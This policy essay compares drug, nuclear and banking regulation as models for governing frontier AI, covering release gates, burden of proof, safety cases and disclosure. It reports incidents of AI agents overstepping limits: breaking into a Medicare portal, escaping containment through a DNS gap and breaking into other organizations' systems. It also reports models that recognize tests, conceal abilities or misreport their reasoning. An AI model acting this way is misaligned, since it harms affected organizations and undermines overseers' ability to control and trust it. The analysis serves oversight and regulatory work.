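Developers retrain models after release to add skills, fix faults or reduce costs, and these updates can create new weaknesses. For example, a model trained to persist with long tasks has more opportunities to do something its users did not want. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of such a model revealed new kinds of failure that earlier evaluations had missed, and that the company paused access.

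A faulty update to a hosted model reaches every customer at once, but the developer can usually undo it just as quickly by restoring the previous version. The developer can also test or delete versions that customers fine-tune through its service, because those versions stay on its computers. If someone fine-tunes downloaded weights, the developer may never find out.

### Harm before release

Release is an obvious time for officials to examine a model because strangers first get access then, but some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved models that no customer was using.

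In June an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and obtained public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was an internal one, without the usual safeguards of a public model, and was researching medical spending. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The company had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in.

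In July a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release escaped its isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI tightened its rules, and in November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, says that OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it cannot yet count on a model's training to prevent harm.

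That isolation failed again on 20 September, when an agent working on a training task that involved searching for information sent questions to an outside chatbot. It got through a gap in the settings for DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the run. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch had failed. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and blocked the route in two independent places. It now has a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function.

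OpenAI describes moving a model to internal deployment as a large change in risk. Employees can then use the model outside its isolated environment, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Internal research projects can also be larger than anything customers run. OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work together on one mathematics problem.

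Some developers may stop releasing their strongest models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources in reporting that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Others want to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Internal use does reduce the risk of misuse, because a company can screen its employees more easily than millions of customers, but it does much less to prevent theft or the developer losing control of the model.

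If a law imposed requirements only at release, a developer could avoid them by keeping the model inside the company, and could still make money by selling scientific results or software the model produced. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing much of the risk management work before the final training run, partly because it is less of a burden then.

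### One model over a year

To compare how the three kinds of regulator would cope with these changes, suppose each relies on the main tool of its regime. The drug-style regulator's main approval decision comes before public release. The reactor-style regulator must approve training, internal use, release and publication of the weights, and it makes the developer check later changes against a safety file. The bank-style regulator has a team at the company but does not require approval at any of these stages.

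| Event | Drug-style regulator | Reactor-style regulator | Bank-style regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **January: training.** An agent finds an unguarded route to the internet. | Knows little before an application. Can order nothing. Misses the escape. | Knows the training plan and security measures. Can refuse permission or set conditions. Misses a gap that the plan left out. | Knows what internal reports contain. Can order a halt. Misses what the company's own monitors miss. |
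| **March: internal use.** Staff let the model work on the company's code. | Knows the early test results. Can advise on further tests. Misses damage inside the company. | Knows how the finished model performed in tests. Can limit its tools and users. Misses faults that appear only in long tasks. | Knows about incidents that staff record. Can order tighter access. Misses patterns buried in millions of logs. |
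| **May: release.** The model completes 20% of simulated break-ins. | Knows the full test file. Can refuse approval or restrict uses. Misses rare failures. | Knows the tests and the record of internal use. Can refuse or set operating limits. Misses uses that customers invent. | Knows the safety staff's private doubts. Can order a delay. Misses the chance if it waits for firmer evidence. |
| **July: a new agent tool.** With the same weights, the model now completes 60%. | Knows about the tool if the developer files a change. Can require a new review. Misses the jump if the developer calls the tool minor. | Knows the developer's written evaluation. Can require an amendment. Misses a danger that the safety file never considered. | Knows about the tool while engineers are building it. Can demand tests first. Misses the jump if nobody repeats the break-in test. |
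| **September: a weakness.** A user posts wording that defeats the main filter. | Knows once reports arrive. Can restrict or withdraw the model. Misses misuse that nobody reports. | Knows once the developer or an inspector reports it. Can order a repair or shutdown. Misses similar weaknesses outside the file. | Knows about as soon as the security staff do. Can order an immediate repair. Misses much of what attackers do elsewhere. |
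| **November: publication of the weights.** | Knows the results of new tests if publication needs its own approval. Can refuse. Misses later alterations. | Knows how the model behaves after experts strip its safeguards. Can refuse. Misses later alterations. | Knows the plan if the team asks. Can forbid it beforehand. Misses its only chance if it acts a day late. |

In July, the drug-style regulator's file still accurately describes the product it tested, but customers are now using something three times as good at breaking into computers. The bank-style team is the most likely to hear about the tool early, but it still needs someone to rerun the test and must be willing to delay a profitable product based on the result.

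When a user finds a weakness in a model's filter in September, the developer can repair the filter and protect every conversation on its service within hours. But if it had published the weights in August, people could have kept running copies without the repair, or without any filter. A regulator deciding on publication must therefore allow for weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

### Steps that nobody can undo

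A rough calculation can indicate when a gate is worth the delay. Let *p* be the probability that a model has a serious hidden danger, *h* the harm it would cause each week, and *t* the number of weeks before someone stops it. The expected harm is *p* × *h* × *t*. Suppose *p* is 2% and *h* is $500 million. The expected harm is $20 million if the developer can withdraw a hosted model within two weeks, but $1 billion if copies of published weights stay dangerous for 100 weeks.

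Suppose an eight-week review would catch half of such dangers, and each week of delay costs the public $5 million in lost benefits. The review would cost $40 million for either model. It would prevent an expected $10 million of harm from the hosted model and $500 million from the published one, so it is worth doing only if the model will be published.

The figures are invented, and harm may not build up week by week. If a single conversation could help somebody start an epidemic, withdrawing the model two weeks later would be too late, so a hosted service would need a gate as well. An internal model can also do something irreversible, such as copying itself to an outside computer. Still, a gate generally matters most before a step the developer cannot reverse, and publishing the weights is the clearest case.

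Publishing a model, unlike hosting it, lets outside researchers study it closely and frees users from depending on the developer's prices or permission. A review delays these benefits, which matters when a model stays current for only a year or so, but a mistaken publication is permanent. A regulator could reduce the harm from this delay by requiring a period of hosted use first, then considering the weaknesses users found when deciding whether to allow publication.

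Supervision matters most while the developer can still change or withdraw the model, because problems found then can be fixed. In the Medicare breach, supervisors could have shortened the delay of about four weeks between OpenAI's own record of the breach and its email to Australia. They would probably not have found the break-in much sooner, since OpenAI itself discovered it only by reviewing billions of runs. Before the September escape, supervisors could have ordered an unannounced test of the kill switch. The escape itself happened too fast for them to help at the time.

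### Can approval keep up with updates?

The speed at which AI changes is a good argument against approving a model once and never reviewing it again, but approval regimes already deal with change. The FDA must approve major manufacturing changes to an approved drug in advance, but a company can make moderate changes after notifying the agency and report minor ones in an annual report. Predetermined change control plans for medical devices and 10 CFR 50.59 for reactors likewise let companies make some changes without a new application.

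If a developer changed its model every two weeks and had to get approval each time, it would file 26 applications a year. If only one change in ten were material, meaning important enough to need a new review, it would file two or three. An agency could manage that if it worked quickly, so the objection depends largely on whether anyone can tell which changes are material.

A rule based on the amount of retraining would be easy to apply but would miss many important changes. On ARC-AGI-3, the scaffolding made about four or five times as much difference as the update from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, and required no retraining. A rule based on test scores would be better, provided that it specified the scaffolding and reasoning effort and used tests with room for improvement. With the adapted scaffolding, the two versions scored 99.9% and 100%, so a regulator using that setup would have seen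 almost no change between them.

Small updates can also add up to a large change. Suppose a rule requires review whenever an update raises a model's score on a hacking test by at least five points. A developer could release six updates that each add three points, raising the score by 18 points without a review. The rule should therefore compare each version with the last one that officials approved, not with the version just before it.

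A developer makes too many changes for officials to examine each one, so in practice it would have to classify its own changes as major or minor, as reactor operators do. Because it would have a commercial reason to call a change minor, inspectors could check a sample of these decisions and repeat some of the tests. A developer that misclassified a change could lose the right to make minor changes without prior approval.

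Urgent repairs need an exception from prior approval. A drug company can strengthen a label warning before the FDA approves the new wording, and an AI developer should likewise be able to tighten a filter or cut off a tool at once and report it afterwards. Retraining is harder to exempt, even if the purpose is safety. Mills's sources say some advanced internal models hide their reasoning or give misleading accounts of it, and retraining a model to fix something else could accidentally make that worse.

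None of these rules would catch a danger that arises without any action by the developer. When a customer builds better scaffolding or a stranger finds a way past a safeguard, the developer has no change to file. Requiring a model to pass new tests at fixed intervals to keep its approval could partly cover such cases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties in the EU and California, takes a step in this direction. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI reconsiders its model reports at least every six months and revises them if further training or new integrations raise the risk. Six months is a long time in this industry, since GPT-6.2 Astra appeared about two months after ARC Prize published its results for GPT-6 Astra. A regulator would probably need approvals to expire sooner.

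## What must be proved, and by whom

A law that requires AI models to pass tests has to define a pass and settle who loses when the results are unclear. Drug, nuclear and banking law each do this differently. The differences matter a great deal for a new technology because the evidence about it is often inconclusive.

### The legal standards

Drug law puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to sell the drug. The FDA must refuse an application if the company has not run adequate safety tests by all reasonably applicable methods, if the results do not show that the drug is safe, or if there is too little information to tell. It must also refuse a drug that lacks substantial evidence of effectiveness. The statute defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, on which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug does what its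 label claims. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld the FDA's rules on what makes a study well controlled and agreed that doctors' impressions were no substitute for such studies.

Whether a drug is legally "safe" depends heavily on its benefits. Chemotherapy can poison patients and still qualify, whereas an equally toxic headache pill would not. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning to dying patients in *United States v. Rutherford* (1979), a case about Laetrile, a supposed cancer remedy made from apricot kernels. The Court said that even for these patients, a drug is unsafe if its possible benefit does not offset its potential to injure or kill.

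Courts also use the phrase "substantial evidence", but for a much weaker test. When they review an agency's findings of fact, they ask whether a reasonable person could accept the evidence as adequate, even if the judge would have decided otherwise. Testimony and documents can be enough, without any experiment. If Congress required "substantial evidence" that an AI model was safe but left out the drug law's definition, courts might well apply their own, and a developer could then comply by submitting a plausible memo.

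For reactors, the Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety but does not define the term. Before the NRC grants an operating licence, it must find reasonable assurance that the plant can run without endangering the public. The applicant has the burden of proof but does not have to show that an accident is impossible.

The leading case concerned a reactor near Detroit that the Atomic Energy Commission conditionally approved in 1956. Labour unions sued, arguing that the agency had to settle the safety questions before construction began. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that a preliminary safety finding was enough for a construction permit, provided that the agency made a definite one before the plant ran. The agency later allowed the plant to run. In October 1966 a loose piece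 of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the core melted, but nobody was injured.

Benefits matter less in licensing reactors than in approving drugs. A federal appeals court held in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987) that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may do so when it decides whether to require more than that. The NRC therefore cannot license an unsafe plant because electricity is scarce, although it considers the need for power in its separate environmental review.

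Banking law puts the burden of proof on the government. To order a bank to stop an unsafe or unsound practice, an agency must bring charges and, unless the bank consents, prove them at a hearing. If the agency fails to prove them, the bank can continue the practice. Congress never defined "unsafe or unsound practice", and courts have disagreed about what it means. One appeals court, in *First National Bank of Eden v. Department of the Treasury* (1978), held that imprudent conduct was enough if it "might" lead to abnormal risk or loss. Another, in *Gulf Federal Savings and Loan v. Federal Home Loan Bank Board* (1981), required a reasonably direct effect on the institution's financial soundness. The definition that two of the bank agencies adopted in 2026 is closer to *Gulf Federal*. The benefits of a practice count only indirectly, through the idea of prudence, since a prudent bank still takes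 risks when it lends.

Who bears the burden of proof helps explain the agencies' powers. The FDA can wait for a company to produce evidence, because the company can't sell its drug without it. Bank examiners have to gather the evidence themselves, so they could do little without their broad access to a bank's records and staff.

### How many trials a drug needs

The drug statute refers to "investigations" in the plural, and the FDA long took this to mean that a company should normally run two successful trials. In 1997 Congress also allowed approval based on one trial plus confirmatory evidence. In February 2026, two of the agency's top officials announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that this would become the norm. Confirmatory evidence can come from animal models, a related disease or other drugs of the same class.

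One trial is therefore now the default under FDA policy, but the law has not changed (Gibson Dunn, *One and Done*), and the agency can still ask for two (BioPharma Dive). Former FDA officials told Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, that they were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. By December, trade advice such as Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* was treating one trial as the working standard.

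The FDA had been moving this way for years. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined approvals from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 novel drugs were most often approved on the basis of one supporting study. Kaplan accepts that this may speed access to treatments but worries about the strength of the evidence. A second trial mainly protects against a useless drug passing by chance. Under the usual statistical convention, such a drug has about a one in 40 chance of passing one trial, but only a one in 1,600 chance of passing two. When the FDA accepts a single trial, the confirmatory evidence has to make up for that difference.

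### The arithmetic of rare harm

A few hundred patients can be enough to show that a drug lowers blood pressure, because the effect appears in many of them. Showing that a disaster almost never happens takes far more testing. Let *p* be the chance of a serious failure in one trial. The chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so if a tester sees no failures in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

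Three hundred trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 100. To support a claim that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

A rate of one catastrophe per million tasks would be far too high. Suppose people give a model 100 billion tasks a year, and the public will accept at most a 1% annual chance of catastrophe. The rate must then be below one in ten trillion tasks. To demonstrate this by testing alone, the developer would need to run 30 trillion trials without a catastrophe, which is 300 times the model's annual use.

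The formula also assumes that somebody notices every failure. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests had found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

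A failure rate means little unless the tester also describes the conditions. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but this should not be treated as the models' failure rate, because about 98% of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access and the models had little opportunity to break into anything. In the original search, the rate was about one in 47,000. The rate was far higher when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

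More testing does not help if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or the models' awareness of being evaluated explains the improvement. If a model recognizes 99% of tests and always behaves well in them, three million clean trials contain only 30,000 informative ones, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If it recognizes every test, the results put no limit on how often it fails in real use.

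The calculation also fails when users search for the worst case. The bound describes an average over some mix of requests, but an attacker chooses the requests most likely to work. Software that makes a million varied attempts against a safeguard with a one-in-a-million failure rate has about a 63% chance of getting through. An attacker who learns from near misses will usually need fewer attempts.

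### Safety cases

Nuclear engineers cannot show that a plant is safe by counting meltdowns, because there are too few reactors and too few accidents. They break the problem into parts, test the parts and use the results to argue that the whole plant is safe. British nuclear regulators call the resulting document a safety case, and the American safety analysis report serves much the same purpose.

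Suppose an AI model can do serious harm only if its trained refusal, an input filter and a monitor all fail. If each fails once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million. The developer could support that figure with about 300 trials of each safeguard without a failure, instead of three million trials of the whole system. But suppose one in ten failures of the trained refusal has a cause that also defeats the filter and the monitor, such as a cleverly worded request. The combined rate is then about one in 1,000. A regulator reading a safety case should therefore spend much of its time checking whether the safeguards are independent.

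Developers have begun to write documents of this kind. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions to be "very low, but not fully negligible". A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they conceal from testers. Another is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all its behaviour without the company knowing. Anthropic bases this second claim partly on experience with earlier models and with training processes it designed to be adversarial. Other claims concern whether monitoring and isolation would prevent a catastrophe if the company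 were wrong about the models.

A regulator could challenge such claims one by one, as the NRC's staff do with a safety analysis. But ratings such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" are harder to combine than the failure rates of pumps. If an argument needs three independent claims to be true and each is 80% likely, it has about a 51% chance of holding. Anthropic acknowledges that the models may recognize tests more often than it believes, which could weaken several claims at once.

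### What a controlled trial of a model could test

A controlled trial needs a treatment, a comparison and an outcome fixed in advance. The closest AI version is an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Researchers could take 200 people with no training in biology and randomly assign half to use the model and the internet, and half to use the internet alone. They would count how many in each group completed a harmless task that stood in for a step in making a weapon. Developers already run such trials. In a reply quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials".

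Even if none of the 100 people with the model succeeded, the success rate among similar people could be as high as 3%, which is a lot if millions can use the model. The result would also apply only to that task, that sort of user, and the model with the scaffolding used in the test.

For hidden aims, it makes sense to run a trial of the detection method. Researchers could plant a secret aim in some models, leave others alone, and ask auditors who don't know which is which to sort them. Like a trial of a diagnostic test, this would show how many flawed models the auditors miss and how many sound ones they wrongly flag. But a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training.

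A general-purpose model has no label limiting its uses, so no single trial can establish that it is safe. Trials could still support particular claims within a safety case, such as "this monitor catches 99% of known attacks". A law could require evidence from controlled trials for those claims and accept reasoned argument for the steps between them.

### A real record under the three standards

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's August report for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe from its models as of July was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently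 ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

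METR has reached similarly divided conclusions about the risk that models will automate research and development. In a review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the company's evidence. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

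An official who accepted METR's findings on misalignment would believe that the models were probably safe and that their developer had not shown it. The law would then largely determine the outcome:

| | If the model were awaiting permission | If the model were already in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Drug standard** | Refuse, and list the missing tests | Require further studies or warnings; withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the case for safety |
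| **Reactor standard** | Ask for more analysis, refuse, or license the model within strict limits | Demand a sworn explanation; order changes or a shutdown if adequate protection is in doubt |
| **Bank standard** | No approval to refuse, since banks can offer most new products without one | Examine the monitoring and criticize it; order a halt only after proving an unsafe practice |

The drug-style regulator has the simplest decision. Great benefits could justify accepting a known risk, or more uncertainty about safety than usual, but they could not replace tests the developer should have run. METR's doubt about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk is close to a statutory ground for refusing approval, inadequate testing. Once a model had approval, the regulator would need new evidence to withdraw it. The examples left out of the public report might be enough if officials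 had not seen them when they approved the model.

The reasonable assurance standard leaves more room for judgement. The argument that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe resembles the argument that a reactor at very low power cannot overheat, and the NRC can license low-power testing before it allows full power. An AI regulator could approve the July models on METR's reasoning and make the licence lapse once a later version or better scaffolding took their capabilities past a stated level. It would first have to require tests that could detect the change, and METR had doubts about such tests.

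METR's findings would give a bank-style regulator the weakest grounds for an order. Under the 2026 definition, the regulator would have to show that harm was likely, but METR's best guess is that the risk is low. The older wording would help, since it required showing only that harm "might" result. Even then, the regulator would have to prove that Anthropic's monitoring fell short of accepted standards, and the industry has few. The regulator could, however, obtain evidence that the reviewers lacked by sampling the monitoring logs and questioning the monitoring staff.

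Access to evidence does not always settle the question. Anthropic shared extensive internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. When informed people cannot agree on what the evidence means, the side with the burden of proof usually loses.

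### A ban or a certificate of ignorance

Critics of a demanding standard argue that it would amount to a ban. Their argument is strong if the law requires a developer to rule out misalignment with confidence, because no developer knows how. Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. A drug company, by contrast, knows what a successful application looks like even if its own product fails. This sort of worry affected California's SB 1047, which originally required developers to provide reasonable assurance against catastrophic harm. In August 2024 its sponsors changed this to reasonable care, a standard from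 negligence law that concerns how a developer behaves more than whether its model is safe.

Experience with drugs suggests that a demanding standard need not shut an industry down. The 1962 rule on effectiveness also applied to drugs that the FDA had allowed onto the market since 1938, and *Hynson* arose from the agency's review of them. By 1984 the FDA had found 2,225 of those products effective and 1,051 ineffective, many of which people had been taking for decades. But the review took nearly 20 years and depended on trial methods that already existed.

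A weak standard creates a different problem, because government approval suggests that somebody has established safety when officials may only have failed to find a danger. If an agency had approved Anthropic's July models on METR's best guess, it would mainly have certified that they were too limited to cause a catastrophe. That reason gets weaker as models become more capable, and an agency that kept relying on it might not notice when it stopped being true. The public might also take more risks with an approved model than with one that nobody had vouched for.

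Cotra's priority is to produce much better evidence before anyone tries to verify whole safety cases. To get that evidence, a law could require developers to run specified trials and report how many failures their monitors miss. Approval would cover only the claims this evidence supported, and would state the assumptions behind them and an expiry date. The kind of judgement METR makes might then be enough to justify a short, limited permission for a hosted model that the developer can withdraw.

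When a developer wants to publish a model's weights, uncertainty should count against the developer, even if this amounts to a ban on releasing the weights of some models.

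## Public review records and confidential supervision

Outsiders can check a regulator's decision only if they can see the evidence behind it. Each agency's disclosure rules and exceptions determine how much outsiders can see.

### The FDA's reviews and rejection letters

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the FDA may not confirm that a pending application exists unless someone has already made that public, and it may not release the application's data before approval. However, the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) allows the commissioner to release a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data, for example so that an advisory committee can discuss it in an open meeting. The U.S. Code (2020) requires the FDA to send any drug with a new active ingredient to such a committee or explain in its decision letter why it did not.

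FDA releases much more after approval. Its *Communicating Drug Approval Information* (2017) tells staff to post the label within about two business days and the approval letter within three. The agency then posts its own reviews, after staff remove confidential commercial information and trade secrets. It is a crime for officials to reveal the trade secrets. The reviews include a summary that must record disagreements with the company and among the reviewers. Posting can be slow, and Public Citizen's *Letter to FDA Addressing Recent Failures to Disclose New Drug Application Approval* complains that the consumer group had to file freedom-of-information requests for five of these files.

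When the FDA refuses to approve a drug, it explains why in a complete response letter. These letters used to stay private unless the agency later approved the drug, and companies could describe them largely as they liked. FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases and found only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons in the releases, about 14%, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. When the agency had called for a new trial, companies left this out about 40% of the time, the FDA reported.

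In July 2025 the FDA posted more than 200 letters, but most were already public because they concerned drugs that had since won approval (Wicks and Butler, 2025, *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*). The larger change came that September, when the agency posted 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications. *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) reports that the FDA had never released such letters before. The agency also promised to publish new letters promptly, with the company's name but without its trade secrets.

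The agency has not followed this policy consistently. It stopped posting the letters in April 2026, after a law firm petitioned for notice before publication on behalf of an unnamed drug company. It confirmed the pause in July and resumed posting within days. In October, FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) listed the letters first among the agency's commitments to openness. In November, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency appeared to have stopped posting them again.

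The policy's legal basis is also in dispute. FDA's *Complete Response Letters* cites the Freedom of Information Act and the drug statute as authority. But Eva Temkin, a lawyer, argues that releasing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the agency's own regulations, according to *Expert*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The FDA has since said it plans a rule to enable the releases (RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*). Redaction also takes staff time. Scott Gottlieb, a former commissioner who had spoken in favour of publishing the letters, later said that this, rather than the industry's objections, had stopped him. If Congress wants an AI agency to publish its refusals, it should put the duty in the statute and fund the redaction.

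### Nuclear dockets

The NRC's regulation on public records, 10 CFR 2.390, makes most licensing documents public unless an exemption applies. Anyone can search an online library for a reactor's application, the staff's questions, the company's answers and the inspection reports. A company that wants to keep a trade secret out of the library must submit an affidavit explaining why. Even if the claim is valid, the NRC must still weigh protecting the company's competitive position against the public's right to know the basis for a decision.

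The rules on disclosing security information are stricter. The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC protect unclassified "safeguards information", such as the positions of guards and alarms. After a security inspection, the public can usually read little more than a cover letter. People whose interests a licence could affect may ask for a hearing, but they must raise a specific dispute and support it with facts or expert opinion. If they need safeguards information to argue their case, they can seek access, which requires a background check and a protective order.

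### What bank examiners keep secret

Banks file detailed financial reports every quarter, and anyone can use them to look up a bank's capital, income and overdue loans. Since 1989 the agencies have also had to publish their final enforcement orders. They may delay publication for a reasonable time if it would seriously threaten the bank's safety and soundness.

By law, ratings, examination reports and matters requiring attention (MRAs) are confidential supervisory information. The Freedom of Information Act has a separate exemption for material in or related to bank examination reports. The agencies' regulations also treat this material as government property, so a bank may not reveal its own rating. It can show the material to its directors and, under certain conditions, to its lawyers and auditors. A court can order disclosure in a lawsuit if the need is great enough, and an agency can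 choose to release its own files. The Federal Reserve did so after Silicon Valley Bank failed, which is how the public learned of the 31 open criticisms.

Supervisors defend this secrecy mainly by arguing that bankers may be franker with examiners if what they hand over won't be published, and that publishing a bad rating might start a run and cause the bank to fail.

The fear of runs has some support, but less than the rules imply. In January 1976 the *Washington Post* reported that two of the country's largest banks, Chase Manhattan and First National City, were on the Comptroller's list of problem banks. Neither suffered a run. Jordan, Peek and Rosengren (2000), in *The Market Reaction to the Disclosure of Supervisory Actions*, studied formal orders against troubled banks and found that share prices fell on the news, without obvious damage to the banking system's stability. In 2009 regulators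 published stress test results for the 19 largest banking companies and named ten that needed more capital. This calmed investors, although the Treasury had promised to supply any capital the companies could not raise.

The best evidence on how publicity affects supervisors comes from the 1989 law that required them to publish their enforcement orders. Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, found that regulators then issued more orders and intervened sooner. The effect was stronger in counties where more people read newspapers, which suggests that officials were responding to public attention. There were drawbacks too. Regulators relied more on signals that outsiders could also see, and the orders contained more boilerplate. Uninsured deposits fell at banks that received orders, and bank failures came faster. The comparison is imperfect because the same law gave regulators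 new powers during a banking crisis. Still, the study gives no reason to think that secrecy makes supervisors act more firmly.

Nobody has measured candour as well, partly because bank ratings have never been public. Nuclear operators have experienced both public and confidential review. The NRC inspects them publicly, but after Three Mile Island they also created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private body that evaluates plants in confidence. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold reports that the institute had given it voluntarily. The court reasoned that the government might stop receiving such reports if it could not keep them private.

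### The same arguments applied to AI

The argument that disclosure could cause bank runs mostly fails for AI. If an agency published a poor safety rating for a developer, some customers might leave and its shares might fall, but its models would not become more dangerous as a result. A developer short of money might cut its safety staff, but that would take months and supervisors could watch for it.

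However, if officials publish wording that defeats a model's filter before the developer has fixed it, many attackers could rush to use it. Information about how to steal a model's weights also deserves protection, as do the positions of guards at a reactor. These risks justify withholding particular details, usually only for a time, but they do not justify hiding that a model failed a test.

A better argument for secrecy is that it encourages candour. A safety researcher who expects her memo to be published may write a blander one, or make her point in person and leave no record. But a regulator that can refuse approval depends less on companies' goodwill. Drug companies give the FDA their trial data even though its reviews will become public. Secrecy would therefore do more to bring out internal doubts and early warnings than to secure test results that a developer must submit anyway.

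The case for openness is strongest where outsiders can correct the published record. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with what medical journals had published about them. Of the trials in the journals, 94% appeared successful, but the FDA had judged only 51% of all 74 to be positive. AI developers also choose which tests to publish, and a regulator's public file would show the others. Smaller companies could also learn from the file which safeguards tend to fail, although officials could share some of those lessons privately.

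If Congress created an AI agency without writing disclosure rules, the information developers gave it would probably stay secret by default. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that business information can be exempt from release if its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Most of what a developer would give the agency fits that description. The owner no longer has to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm.

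### What AI developers disclose now

Frontier developers already publish system cards, long documents that describe a new model's tests and safeguards, and some publish broader risk reports. California's SB 53 turned part of this custom into a duty. Other information goes only to officials:

| Disclosure | Who receives it | What the developer can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| **California: safety framework and report on each new model** | The public | Trade secrets, and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
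| **California: summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use** | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The public has no right to see them |
| **California: reports of critical safety incidents** | The same office | The public gets only an anonymized yearly summary |
| **EU code of practice: safety framework and model reports** | The European Commission's AI Office | Very little from the office; commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards from the public summaries |
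| **Voluntary risk reports** | The public, and sometimes chosen reviewers | Anything the developer prefers not to include |

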